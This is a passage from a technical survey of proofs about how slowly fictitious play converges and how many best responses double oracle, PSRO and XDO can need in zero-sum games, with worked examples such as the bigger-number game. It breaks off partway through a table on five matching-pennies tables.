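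By the time the players return to the first copy, their plays elsewhere have undone much of its progress. Its moves now compare with one another as they would much earlier in an ordinary game of rock-paper-scissors, when cycles were shorter and the highest score rose faster. But the players keep the score they have already accumulated.

The j-th stay in a copy lasts about 108j² rounds and raises the highest score by about 4j. Over j stays, this adds up to about 36j³ rounds and a highest score of about 2j². The gap after t rounds is then about 4j²/(36j³) = 1/(9j), or about 0.37 × t^(−1/3). Wang's simulation gave 0.36 × t^(−1/3).

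### Exponents as small as one likes

Wang's result left open whether fictitious play without ties can converge more slowly than t^(−1/3). In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved that it can. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which every best response after a prescribed first move is unique and the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), so no single positive exponent works for all games. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and formalized it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

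The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly embeds the current game in a larger, slower one. In the first enlargement, call one run of each of the three moves a phase. Phase q lasts a number of rounds proportional to q and raises the highest score by 1. The enlarged game has seven more actions, and play in it goes as follows:

1. In round q of a larger cycle, the players go through the rock-paper-scissors phases numbered q to 2q − 1. These q phases raise the highest score by q and take a number of moves proportional to q².
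2. An endpoint action, whose score has stayed just below the highest throughout, overtakes the others exactly when the last phase ends. Both players choose it once.
3. This makes the first of three early reset actions the best response. Playing the early reset actions lowers the scores of Rock, Paper and Scissors, which keeps these moves out of contention for the time being.
4. Three late reset actions follow, and playing them raises the scores of Rock, Paper and Scissors again. The reset ends when those scores differ from one another as they should at the start of phase q + 1. All of them are now higher by the same amount.

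Best responses depend only on differences between scores, so the next larger cycle begins as if phases q + 1 to 2q − 1 had never happened. The reset also takes a number of moves proportional to q², and the highest score hardly changes during it. After q larger cycles, the highest score is therefore proportional to q² and the number of moves to q³. Dividing the score by the number of moves gives a value proportional to 1/q, so the rate is t^(−1/3). Enlarging the game again, by bundling phases of this new game in the same way, changes the rate to t^(−1/4).

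All this is hard to achieve with payoffs that stay fixed for infinitely many cycles. In these games, action a's payoff against action b is the negative of b's payoff against a. Each payoff between a reset action and an older action therefore determines both how the reset changes the older action's score and how the long runs before the reset change the reset action's score. The reset action must not take the lead too early.

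The proof uses polynomials in q for all the required scores and run lengths, so matching a finite number of coefficients makes the equations hold in every cycle. In the step from exponent −1/k to −1/(k+1), the polynomials have k + 1 coefficients, and each of the two groups contains k + 1 reset actions. With the endpoint action, the step adds 2k + 3 actions.

Enlarging Wang's game by repeatedly copying it would have made the number of actions grow exponentially with k, whereas keeping a single copy makes it grow only quadratically. This result is still far from Robinson's bound. With twenty actions per player, the construction slows convergence to t^(−1/4), while the bound allows convergence as slow as t^(−1/38). Nobody knows which rate is closer to the true worst case when ties cannot be exploited.

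### From rates to rounds

If the constant were 1, a gap of 0.01 would require t^(−1/k) = 0.01, or 100^k rounds.

| k | Actions per player | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, constant aside | Factor for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ | 100 |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ | 1,000 |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ | 10,000 |

The constants can change these counts a lot. Rock-paper-scissors takes about 18,000 rounds instead of 10⁴. Wang's game takes a little over 100,000 instead of a million, according to his exact formulas, which include the effect of the first move. The difference between the two games is larger for smaller gaps. A gap of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million rounds in rock-paper-scissors and about 54 million in Wang's game.

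The games from 2026 have extreme constants. If the eleven-action game is scaled so that its largest payoff is 1, its gap in the long run is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ × t^(−1/3). The first move sets the highest score to 1 and later moves barely change it for a while, so the gap starts out at about 2/t and falls to 0.01 after roughly 200 rounds, long before the long-run formula applies.

This scale makes the gap look small, because the largest payoff comes into play only in the first round. But even in the original units, where later payoffs reach 7.5, the long-run constant is only about 0.0001. In the twenty-action game, the first larger cycle alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. Checking its behaviour required a program that verified enormous blocks of rounds at once.

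These games are therefore no evidence that anyone will need 10⁸ rounds to reach a gap of 0.01. They do establish the last column of the table, which shows that each further digit of accuracy takes 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times as many rounds once a run has settled into its long-run rate. The paper attributes the huge numbers to cautious choices in the proof and does not claim that slow games require them. Wang's game has ordinary payoffs, which suggests that at least the cubic case doesn't require huge numbers.

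### What a small gap leaves open

Exploitability can also fall quickly while the strategies stay far from equilibrium. Brandt and colleagues give an example with three actions, where ε is a small positive number:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0 | −1 | −ε |
| **Second** | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| **Third** | ε | ε | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the third action. If they start with the first action and ε is 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, both then choose the second action for more than a million rounds before they try the third. However, their gap after t rounds is 2/t throughout, so it falls to 0.01 after 200 rounds. The gap is small because the second action is nearly as good as the third, and exploitability measures only what a player could gain by switching.

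When a game has many equilibria, the average strategies may also keep changing forever. For example, in a version of two-place hide-and-seek where the hider can pay the seeker ¼ instead of hiding, the hider's only equilibrium strategy is to pay, but the seeker can look in the first place with any probability from ¼ to ¾. Moon (2026) proved in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in games of this kind the seeker's average strategy approaches the set of equilibrium strategies but never settles on one of them, no matter how the players break ties. A changing average strategy therefore doesn't imply that exploitability is still high.

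### What carries over to NFSP

NFSP uses the same equal-weight averaging that makes fictitious play slow. Fictitious play can be slow on game trees too, because each payoff table on which it converges slowly is also a small game tree with one infostate per player. Exact fictitious play on that tree makes the same moves and converges at the same rate.

The theorems do not apply to NFSP. They cover one run from a prescribed first move, in which each player plays an exact best response to the plain average of the opponent's past play. An NFSP agent responds to a mixture that gives extra weight to the opponent's newest response, its networks update continually instead of in rounds, and its best responses are approximate.

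Those errors could easily disrupt the slow runs. In the eleven-action game, the smallest nonzero payoff is about 9 × 10⁻²⁴, and Abernethy and colleagues (2026) warn that ordinary computer arithmetic would soon produce the wrong sequence of moves. Wang's game is less sensitive to small errors, and he could simulate it with ordinary arithmetic. Still, when play passes from one copy to the next, the new best move leads by only 1/27 of a point in total. After 100,000 rounds, that is less than 0.0000004 per round, far too little for a learning agent to detect. An agent that switched late might go through much the same slow cycle or break out of it, and the proofs do not show which.

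The right kind of noise can guarantee faster convergence. In *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, Dziwoki and Horčík (2026) add an independent random number to each pure strategy's score before picking the best one. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution of suitable scale, a strategy's chance of being picked grows exponentially with its score. Fictitious play then becomes a standard algorithm with low regret against any opponent. With n pure strategies, the expected number of rounds needed to reach a gap of ε is at most of order log(n)/ε².

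With payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula gives about 176,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01 with eleven strategies, and about 527,000 with a million. A run of that length succeeds with probability at least one half, and if it fails, the players start again. In a game tree with A actions at each of I infostates, the logarithm of the number of strategies is I × log(A), so the bound grows only in proportion to the number of infostates.

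However, adding a separate random number to every pure strategy is impractical in a large game because there are too many strategies, so Dziwoki and Horčík perturb the rewards inside the game instead. This reduced the number of rounds in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover this method. It also doesn't cover NFSP, where the errors come from imperfect training and nobody chooses their distribution.

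### Choosing the step size

Fictitious play is slow partly because its steps shrink on a fixed schedule. As a possible remedy, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, keep the best responses but move the averages towards them by whatever fraction gives the smallest duality gap.

A fully greedy version of this can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, when both players start with Rock, the best first step is two thirds of the way to Paper, which reduces the gap from 2 to 0.67. Paper and Scissors are now equally good responses. If the players pick Paper again, any further step towards it increases the gap, so the best step is zero and the strategies stop changing. Almost Greedy Fictitious Play therefore uses a minimum step δ.

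Markakis and Santorinaios state a rate of 1/(κT) after T rounds, where κ depends on the game. The method stops improving at a gap of order √(δ/κ) unless δ shrinks during the run. They base κ on the ratio of the best response's lead over the next-best one to the current duality gap, but they could not bound κ. As written, their proof doesn't establish the rate, because it needs the ratio to be at least κ in every round, while they define κ as the ratio's largest value. The ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero when the best two responses nearly tie.

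Their experiments are more convincing. In random games with 50 and 500 actions per player, the gap shrank roughly as n/T, where n is the number of actions, until it reached the floor set by δ. At that rate, a game with 50 actions needs about 5,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01, and each further digit of accuracy takes ten times as many rounds, instead of a hundred times. In one such game, ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds to reach a gap of 0.0001, and the new method took just over 4.

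These timings are for games small enough to store as a table. To find the best step in each round, the method tries about 50 step sizes and computes both players' best responses to the averages that each one produces. With a table, this takes little arithmetic. If an agent had to learn every best response, a direct implementation would need about a hundred training runs to choose a single step.

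## Proofs about how many best responses double oracle can need

Double oracle has to add each strategy to its populations only once, so the number of best responses it needs depends on how many strategies it adds before the populations contain the support of an equilibrium of the full game.

### Nine plans where three would do

McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO with exact best responses on the two-table version of rock-paper-scissors described earlier, in which player 1 openly picks the table. Player 1 has six pure strategies, one for each combination of table and move. Player 2 has nine plans, such as RP, which means Rock at the first table and Paper at the second.

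Player 2 needs only three of the nine plans, such as RR, PP and SS with equal probability, or RP, PS and SR with equal probability. But PSRO added all nine plans in 122 of 150 trials from random starting populations, and all six of player 1's strategies in every trial.

Working through an example by hand shows how double oracle adds unhelpful plans. Suppose player 1 starts with Rock at the first table, player 2 starts with RR, and ties are broken in favor of the first table and Rock.

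1. Player 1's best response to RR is Paper at the first table. Player 2's best response is to play Paper there too. Player 1 never visits the second table, so every move there is equally good, and the tie rule fills in Rock. The new plan is PR.
2. Both players now play Paper at the first table. Player 1 adds Scissors there, and player 2 adds SR.
3. Player 2 can now mix RR, PR and SR equally, which is safe at the first table. At the second table all three plans play Rock, so player 1 switches tables and wins every time with Paper.

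Adding RP and RS would not fix this. PR and SR would still be the only plans with Paper and Scissors, respectively, at the first table, so each would need a weight of one third. Player 2 would then play Rock at the second table at least two thirds of the time. Double oracle therefore has to add more plans, although three plans would have been enough with a different choice at the unvisited table.

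### An exponential upper bound and a linear lower bound

McAleer and colleagues write that PSRO may need a number of rounds exponential in the number of infostates. They prove this only as an upper bound, by showing that PSRO stops after at most as many rounds as the two players have pure strategies. They remark that some games reach this bound, but the general lower bound they prove is linear.

The lower bound uses k copies of generalized matching pennies. Chance picks a copy, both players see which one, and each player chooses one of n actions. Player 1 wants the actions to match and player 2 wants them to differ. In the perturbed version, the reward for a match depends on the copy and the action.

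With suitable rewards, player 2's equilibrium strategy can assign any positive probabilities to the actions. For player 2 to use three actions with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, matching them must be worth 2, 4 and 4 points more to player 1 than missing, so that player 1 expects the same reward from every action.

The rest of the proof is a dimension count. Player 2's strategy has n − 1 free probabilities in each copy, or k(n − 1) in total. A mixture of m pure strategies has only m − 1 free weights. If m is at most k(n − 1), the mixtures over one population form a set of lower dimension than the space of all strategies. There are finitely many populations of that size, so their mixtures cannot cover the whole space, just as finitely many lines cannot cover a plane. Some perturbed game therefore has an equilibrium that no such population can reproduce, or even approximate beyond a certain accuracy.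 PSRO needs at least k(n − 1) + 1 rounds to solve that game.

| Copies with three actions each | Proved minimum for some perturbed game | Proved maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 rounds | 18 rounds |
| 10 | 21 | 118,098 |
| 20 | 41 | About 7 billion |

Counting dimensions more carefully could not close this gap. By Carathéodory's theorem, every strategy in these games is equivalent to a mixture of at most k(n − 1) + 1 pure strategies, so a small enough population always exists. An exponential lower bound for such games has to show that double oracle keeps adding strategies other than the few it needs.

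McAleer and colleagues also ran perturbed games with 2 to 128 copies. As the number of copies grew, PSRO could no longer reach low exploitability in the available running time, while CFR and XDO still could. XDO's own upper bound is linear in the number of infostates. The comparison is in hours of computation, so it doesn't show whether the number of rounds grows linearly or exponentially.

### A slow game with a simple answer

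Zhang and Sandholm proved exponential lower bounds in 2024 on the number of best responses double oracle can need. They represent a game as a graph of states, where different sequences of moves may lead to the same state. This graph can be far smaller than the game tree, which has a separate branch for every sequence.

In the first example, one player picks a string of k bits, one bit at a time, and the other tries to guess it. The game has only about k states, since it ends at the first wrong guess. At equilibrium both players choose all 2ᵏ strings with equal probability, so double oracle has to add all of them to solve the game exactly. This is a weak counterexample, because any algorithm that outputs a list of pure strategies would have to list them all. Double oracle also needs only on the order of 1/ε rounds to reach an error of ε, however long the strings are.

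Zhang and Sandholm therefore looked for games in which a single pure strategy is the answer and double oracle still takes exponentially long to get near it. In their "bigger-number game", both players name a number at the same time. The bigger number earns 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. With four numbers, the row player's payoffs are:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
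| **0** | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **1** | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The highest number beats all the others, so the only equilibrium is for both players to name it. If both start at 0, double oracle runs as follows, with exploitability as the sum of the two players' gains:

| Round | Each player's population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Exploitability |
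|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | None gains | 0 |

Any higher number would win, but the bonus for winning by one makes the next number up the best response. Exploitability stays at its maximum until the last round, so a run stopped early returns a maximally exploitable strategy.

Using a different mixture over the population would not speed this up. Let h be the highest number the opponent names with positive probability, and let w be that probability. Naming h + 1 earns 1 + w, and naming anything higher earns 1. A best response is therefore at most h + 1, and the highest number in either population rises by at most one per round.

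A random start doesn't help much either. Both players start in the lower half of the range with probability about one quarter, and they then need at least about half as many rounds as there are numbers.

**Fitting 2ᵏ numbers into a small game.** The players write their numbers in binary, choosing one bit each at the same time, starting with the most significant. Neither sees the other's bits. The game only has to keep track of the difference d between the two numbers so far. If the next bits are a and b, the new difference is

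d′ = 2d + a − b.

If the difference d is 0, it next becomes −1, 0 or 1. If d is 1, it stays at 1 only if the leader plays 0 and the other player plays 1; otherwise it becomes 2 or 3. Once d is 2 or more, it can never fall below 2, so the leader is certain to win by more than one and the game can end at once. The same holds with the players reversed. Each step therefore needs only three states: level, first player ahead by one, and second player ahead by one.

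For example, 2 against 1 is 10 against 01 in binary. The first player leads by one after the first bit and still leads by one after the second, and the win earns 2 points. With 3 against 1, or 11 against 01, the lead grows from one to two, and the win earns 1 point.

With k = 20, the game has about 60 states, and each player has 1,048,576 pure strategies. Starting from 0, double oracle adds all of them.

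The number of rounds grows exponentially in the size of the graph of states, but not in the size of the tree. In the tree, a player's infostate includes all the bits the player has chosen so far, so each player has 2ᵏ − 1 infostates, which is about the same as the number of rounds. The theorem is informative about games with short rules and enormous trees. It leaves open whether double oracle can be exponentially slow in games whose trees are small enough to write out.

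### What the five theorems assume

Zhang and Sandholm prove five theorems, with different assumptions about the game and about how double oracle makes choices that its definition leaves open. These choices are which strategies to start from, which equilibrium of the restricted game to use if there are several, and which best response to add if several tie. "Worst case" in the table means that these choices are the ones that make the run longest. In every row, the number of rounds is exponential in k while the number of states is at most polynomial in k.

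| Theorem | Both players see the state | Written as a tree | Pure strategies needed at equilibrium | Starting strategies | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Slow for errors below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, guess the string | Yes | No | Exponentially many | Any | Any | Any | Exponentially small in k |
| 3.2, bigger number | No | No | 1 | Random | Unique | Unique | A constant |
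| 3.3, bigger number without the bonus | Yes | No | 1 | Random | Unique | Worst case | A constant |
| 3.4, not zero-sum | No | Yes | 1 | Worst case | Worst case | Any | Order 1/k |
| 3.5 | Yes | Yes | 2 | Worst case | Worst case | Worst case | Order 1/k |

Theorem 3.3 drops the bonus, so every winning number earns 1 point. The state then only records whether the bits have matched so far, because the first difference decides the winner. Seeing the state gives the players no useful information, since the game continues only while their bits match. But all numbers above the opponent's now tie as best responses, and the run is slow only if the oracle always picks the smallest of them.

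An ordinary solver would not pick it. Dziwoki and Horčík point out that backward induction, which finds the best action in each state by working back from the end, returns a string of all ones when the opponent's first bit is 0. A first bit of 1 has already won, so the later bits don't matter, but backward induction still chooses the best bit at those unreached states. The string of all ones is the highest number, so double oracle would find the equilibrium strategy in its first round. The wasted rounds in the game with two rock-paper-scissors tables also came from arbitrary choices in parts of the game that play did not reach.

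Theorem 3.4 covers a game that is not zero-sum, in which both players lose points unless their numbers are equal or differ by one. So Theorem 3.5 is the only one of the five about zero-sum games written as trees, the setting in which XDO has its linear guarantee. Its result depends on the worst-case choice of starting strategies, restricted equilibria and best responses. The error below which the game is slow to solve also shrinks as k grows, so a user who accepts a fixed error may not encounter the problem in the larger games of the family.

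Zhang and Sandholm consider a slightly modified double oracle that adds a response only if it improves on the current mixture by a set margin. This version does not need exponentially many rounds on the game in Theorem 3.5, but it still does on the games in the other four theorems.

The exponential lower bounds are thus robust for compactly described games but fragile for zero-sum game trees. Zhang and Sandholm observe that double oracle is usually fast in practice, needing only tens or hundreds of rounds to play strongly in games far too large to enumerate.

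### Later work on the open cases

In 2025, Wang removed the assumption of adversarial tie-breaking for fictitious play. Nobody appears to have done the same for double oracle on zero-sum game trees. It remains open whether a small tree can force exponentially many rounds no matter how ties are broken, and whether some sensible tie-breaking rule always avoids them.

Dziwoki and Horčík gave a partial answer for the games with bigger numbers. They randomly perturbed the oracle's payoffs, as in their version of fictitious play, but still solved the restricted game exactly, as double oracle does.

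Without the bonus, the noise lies between −½ and ½. This is too small to make a losing or drawing number score above a winning one, so it only makes the oracle choose at random among the tied winners. On average, a random choice covers about half the remaining distance to the top. With n numbers, double oracle then finishes in at most 1 + 4 ln n rounds on average. For 1,048,576 numbers, that is about 57 rounds instead of more than a million. The slow run in Theorem 3.3 therefore depends on unlucky tie-breaking, and choosing at random is enough to avoid it.

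With the bonus, the best response is unique, so breaking ties at random has no effect. Dziwoki and Horčík use noise between −1 and 1, which sometimes makes a number worth 1 point score higher than the one worth 2. The oracle then returns that number instead of the true best response and skips ahead. On average, at most about three quarters of the distance remains after such a step, so the number of rounds is again logarithmic in n.

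They leave open whether noisy double oracle is this fast in every game. In their experiments, it also needed fewer rounds than ordinary double oracle in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, and in Morra, a finger-guessing game. In games with random payoffs, it was no faster, and too much noise made it slower.

Every N-by-N zero-sum game has an approximate equilibrium that uses only about log N pure strategies per player. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, proved that no algorithm can find such an equilibrium in about log N rounds in every game if it learns about the payoffs only through best responses. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) restates the bound for games with payoffs of 1 and −1. Even if an algorithm can make random choices and look up individual payoffs, it cannot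 guarantee finding the game's value to within ¼, with probability above two thirds, in less than about √N/log³N time.

For N = 2ᵏ, this bound is still exponential in k. It does not apply to noisy fictitious play, which uses a stronger oracle. Adding a separate random number to every strategy's payoff requires information that an ordinary best response does not provide. Hazan and Koren also gave an algorithm that nearly matches the bound, with a running time of order √N for a fixed accuracy, so double oracle's worst case of N rounds is far from the best possible. Their lower bound does not settle the open case either, because it allows any payoff table, and the hard tables need not come from small game trees.

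Newer theoretical work takes the number of strategies as given and studies how quickly a solver can find good weights for them. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) studies methods that adjust the weights a little in each learning round instead of solving every restricted game. Online Double Oracle, an earlier method of this type, resets all weights to be equal whenever a new strategy enters. Virtual Double Oracle gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This weight is easy to compute because a strategy's total payoff against all past play equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy.

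If the larger final population has m strategies, the error after T learning rounds is of order √(m/T), compared with √(m ln m/T) for the earlier method. The improvement assumes that the total disruption from adding strategies grows at most linearly with m. Wang and colleagues support this assumption with measurements but do not prove it in general. The error counts only deviations to strategies in the final populations. The theorem does not limit m, and in the bigger-number game, if the populations start from 0, m would have to reach 2ᵏ before the equilibrium strategy entered.

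### Rules that see only the restricted table

Double oracle responds to an equilibrium of the restricted game, but PSRO can respond to other mixtures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* whether a better choice of mixture could prevent the worst case.

The proofs cover any rule that computes a mixture using only the payoffs in the restricted game's table, as most standard rules do. The oracle is exact, and the games are symmetric, so one population serves both players. A run counts as finished as soon as some mixture over the population is an equilibrium, even if the rule would not choose that mixture.

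Their Theorem 3.2 states that for every such rule, every starting strategy and every N, there is an N-by-N game in which PSRO either never finishes or has to add every pure strategy first, which takes at least N − 1 rounds. The proof fills in the payoff table while the rule is running:

1. Apply the rule to the strategies found so far. Its mixture depends only on payoffs that are already in the table.
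2. If one of these strategies already does well enough against the mixture, let it be the best response. PSRO then learns nothing new in this round.
3. Otherwise, create a new strategy that is the best response to the mixture and beats every earlier strategy. It must also do worse than the existing best response against each earlier mixture, or PSRO would have found it sooner.
4. Repeat until the table has N strategies.

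Each requirement in the third step is a linear inequality in the new strategy's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a standard test of whether linear inequalities have a solution, to prove that suitable payoffs always exist. The last strategy beats all the others and is therefore an equilibrium, but PSRO cannot find it until all the others are in the population. If the rule never leaves the second step, PSRO never finishes.

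Every rule reaches this worst case in the bigger-number game started at 0, because the best response to any mixture is at most one above the highest number in it. A rule that knew the whole table would be just as slow there, so limited information does not explain the slowness in this game. Theorem 3.3 gives games in which limited information does cause the slowness.

The theorem concerns games with an equilibrium that mixes S pure strategies, for any odd S up to N. (Except in special cases, equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games mix an odd number of strategies, such as the three in rock-paper-scissors.) For any rule that uses only the restricted table, there is a game of this kind in which the rule shows the worst-case behaviour, while another rule finishes within S + 2 or N − 1 rounds, whichever is smaller.

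A small change to the bigger-number game illustrates the effect. With the numbers 0 to 99, let 99 earn 1.8 points instead of 1 against every number below 98, but still 2 against 98. Suppose PSRO starts at 0 and responds to the equilibrium of the restricted game. That equilibrium is always the highest number found so far, and the next number earns 2 against it, more than the 1.8 that 99 would earn by skipping ahead. PSRO therefore still climbs one step at a time and needs 99 rounds.

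Now suppose PSRO weights all its strategies equally. In the first round it adds 1, as before. In the second round it responds to an equal mixture of 0 and 1:

| Response | Against 0 | Against 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 to 98 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The best response to the mixture is strategy 99, the equilibrium strategy, so PSRO finishes after two rounds instead of 99. A specialist earns more than the best all-round strategy against a single opponent strategy, but not against the mixture.

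This example forces only the equilibrium rule to use many best responses. To do the same for an arbitrary rule, the proof of Theorem 3.3 tracks a "shortcut", a mixture over the first three strategies that is less exploitable than the mixtures the rule has already responded to. This leaves enough freedom in the last strategy's payoffs to make it the unique best response to the shortcut without affecting earlier rounds. A rule given the shortcut needs two rounds to add the other two of the first three strategies and a third to find the equilibrium.

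For a mixed equilibrium, the proof replaces the last strategy with S near-copies whose payoffs against one another make them all necessary. Their payoffs against the first three strategies differ slightly, so double oracle can add the copies one at a time in response to S slightly different mixtures, which takes S + 2 rounds in total.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build 100-by-100 games with equilibria of different sizes, each designed to slow one standard rule. The targeted rule made slow progress, while the specially informed rule reached equilibrium within the predicted number of rounds, which is three for a pure equilibrium. The informed rule is of no practical use, because finding the shortcut requires the full payoff table. They use it to argue for collecting some information from outside the restricted game. Their algorithm, Global PSRO, does this by comparing several candidate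 responses before adding any.

The games are also artificial in a way the bigger-number game is not, because their payoffs are chosen to make a particular rule slow. The theorem does not show that the resulting tables can be described compactly as trees or graphs of states. It proves that every rule based on the restricted table alone is slow in some game, but not that any of these rules is slow in poker or Stratego.

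## Proofs that mixing at every decision needs fewer best responses

In double oracle, a player must draw one complete plan before the game. This is why, in the game with two rock-paper-scissors tables, even the five plans RR, PR, SR, RP and RS were not enough for player 2 to be safe at both tables.

Now suppose that at each table, player 2 may make any move that some plan in the population makes there. The same five plans then include Rock, Paper and Scissors at both tables, so player 2 can choose uniformly at each one, which is an equilibrium strategy. The restricted game is now a smaller game tree, with fewer actions at each infostate, instead of a payoff matrix with one row per plan.

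Each best response adds more strategies to a restricted tree than to a restricted table, because the tree lets a player switch between plans at every infostate. If two plans disagree at all ten of a player's infostates, a table gives that player two rows, while a tree allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Sequence-form double oracle and XDO both use restricted trees, and the number of rounds each needs provably grows at most linearly with the size of the game tree.

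### Sequence-form double oracle

A sequence is the list of a player's own actions up to some point in the game. Under perfect recall, only one sequence leads to each infostate, so a player has one sequence for every action at every infostate, plus the empty sequence. In the two-table game, Player 2 has seven sequences and nine plans, and the difference grows quickly in larger games.

A solver can work with the realization probability r of each sequence. If σ is the sequence leading to an infostate, these numbers have to satisfy

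r(∅) = 1

Σ_a r(σa) = r(σ),

where σa is σ followed by action a. The second equation holds at every infostate and says that the player must take exactly one of the actions there. In the 1990s Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel used these equations to write a linear program that finds an equilibrium and whose size is linear in the size of the tree. Even that program becomes too large to store for big games.

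Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014), in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, build the program up gradually:

1. Give each player a default strategy, such as taking the first listed action at every infostate. At first, no sequences are allowed and both players follow their defaults.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which players may use only the allowed sequences. Wherever the restricted game does not cover an infostate, the player there follows the default strategy.
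3. Search the whole game for each player's best response, and list the sequences that it uses.
4. If neither best response improves on the restricted game's value, stop. Otherwise allow the new sequences and return to the second step.

Allowed sequences can be incompatible. In an example from the paper, the first player chooses A or B, and the second player chooses x or y without seeing that choice. The first player then chooses between C and D after A and x, or between E and F after A and y.

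In the first round, the first player's best response is A followed by D, and the second player's is y. But D is available only after x, which the second player is not yet allowed to play. A and y are both allowed, and together they lead to a position where the first player has no allowed action. The algorithm treats this position as a temporary endpoint.

The temporary endpoint needs a payoff, and a careless choice can produce a wrong answer. Suppose E gives the first player −2 and F gives −3. If the algorithm counted the endpoint as 0, neither action would look like an improvement, so neither would enter the restricted game, and the algorithm could stop with a strategy that relies on a payoff nobody can obtain. Bošanský and colleagues therefore use the payoff that the player to move would get from the default strategy against a best-responding opponent. That player can always secure at least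 this much, so the estimate is never too high for them.

Bošanský and colleagues proved that, with this rule, every round before the last adds at least one action to the restricted game. The tree has finitely many actions, so the algorithm stops, and the final strategies are an equilibrium of the full game.

### How XDO differs

XDO adds complete plans to its population, as ordinary double oracle does, but lets players recombine them:

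1. Start each player with one complete plan.
2. Form a restricted tree. At each infostate, keep only the actions that some plan in the population chooses there.
3. Solve the restricted tree approximately, usually with CFR, until its players could gain no more than ε by switching to other strategies within it.
4. Compute each player's best response in the full game, where all actions are available.
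5. If neither best response gains more than ε, stop. Otherwise add both plans to the populations and return to the second step.

Every plan covers every infostate, so the restricted tree always has at least one action wherever a player has to move. XDO therefore needs neither temporary endpoints nor a default strategy.

*Supplementary Materials For XDO* (2021) runs both algorithms on the example above. XDO's first plan for the first player is A, then D after x and F after y, with H as the choice after B. If the second player chooses y, the restricted game continues with F. XDO finishes in three steps and sequence-form double oracle in four.

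Sequence-form double oracle adds only the actions a best response uses, so its restricted games stay smaller than XDO's. XDO also adds whatever actions the best response specifies in parts of the game that play did not reach. Some of these are useful later, but others make the tree larger for no benefit.

### Why the number of rounds is linear

If a round of XDO is not the last, one player's best response gains more than ε over the restricted solution. That solution is already within ε of the best this player can do with the actions in the restricted tree, so the best response must use, at some infostate, an action that no plan in the population chose there. XDO adds this action to the tree and never removes it, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of actions summed over all infostates.

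McAleer and colleagues state the bound in terms of infostates. Each new action leads to at least one infostate that the earlier plans did not cover, so XDO stops within as many rounds as the two players have infostates in total. This total must include the infostates players are in after their last action. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) uses the same bound but counts only the infostates where a player makes a decision. That version, unlike a bound that counts actions, fails even for one game of rock-paper-scissors, which has two such infostates but took three rounds in the run shown earlier.

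The bound is linear in the size of the tree, which may be enormous. In the bigger-number game with 20 bits, for example, each player has more than a million infostates. The number of rounds XDO needs in this game depends on choices that do not affect the plans' payoffs.

Both players start at 0, and the best response to the highest number found so far is always the next number up. A plan for 0 also has to say which bits the player would write after a 1, although a player who follows the plan never writes a 1. Suppose that it specifies more 1s. With three bits, XDO then runs as follows:

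| Round | Highest number in the restricted tree | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 001 |
| 2 | 001 | 010 |
| 3 | 011 | 100 |
| 4 | 111 | None gains |

The best response 010 adds a 1 as the second bit, and the starting plan already includes another 1 after it. The players can therefore combine the two plans to produce 011, which neither plan produces alone. Adding 100 likewise makes 111 possible. With 20 bits, XDO finishes in 21 rounds, while double oracle needs 1,048,576.

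If every plan instead specifies 0s at the decisions it never reaches, recombining plans produces no new numbers. XDO then advances one number per round, as double oracle does, and also needs 1,048,576 rounds. This is consistent with XDO's guarantee, which is linear in the number of infostates, because that number doubles with each additional bit.

### Five tables with three actions

The copies of generalized matching pennies that McAleer and colleagues used for PSRO's lower bound show the advantage of recombination more clearly. Suppose there are five copies, or tables, with actions a, b and c, and player 1 again wants the actions to match. If both players start with a at every table and break ties alphabetically, XDO does the following at each table:

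| Round | Player 1's actions | Player 2's actions | Restricted equilibrium | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | Both play a | b for player 2 |
| 2 | a | a, b | Player 2 plays b | b for player 1 |
| 3 | a, b | a, b | Both mix equally | c for player 2 |
| 4 | a, b | a, b, c | Player 2 plays c | c for player 1 |
| 5 | a, b, c | a, b, c | Both mix equally | None |

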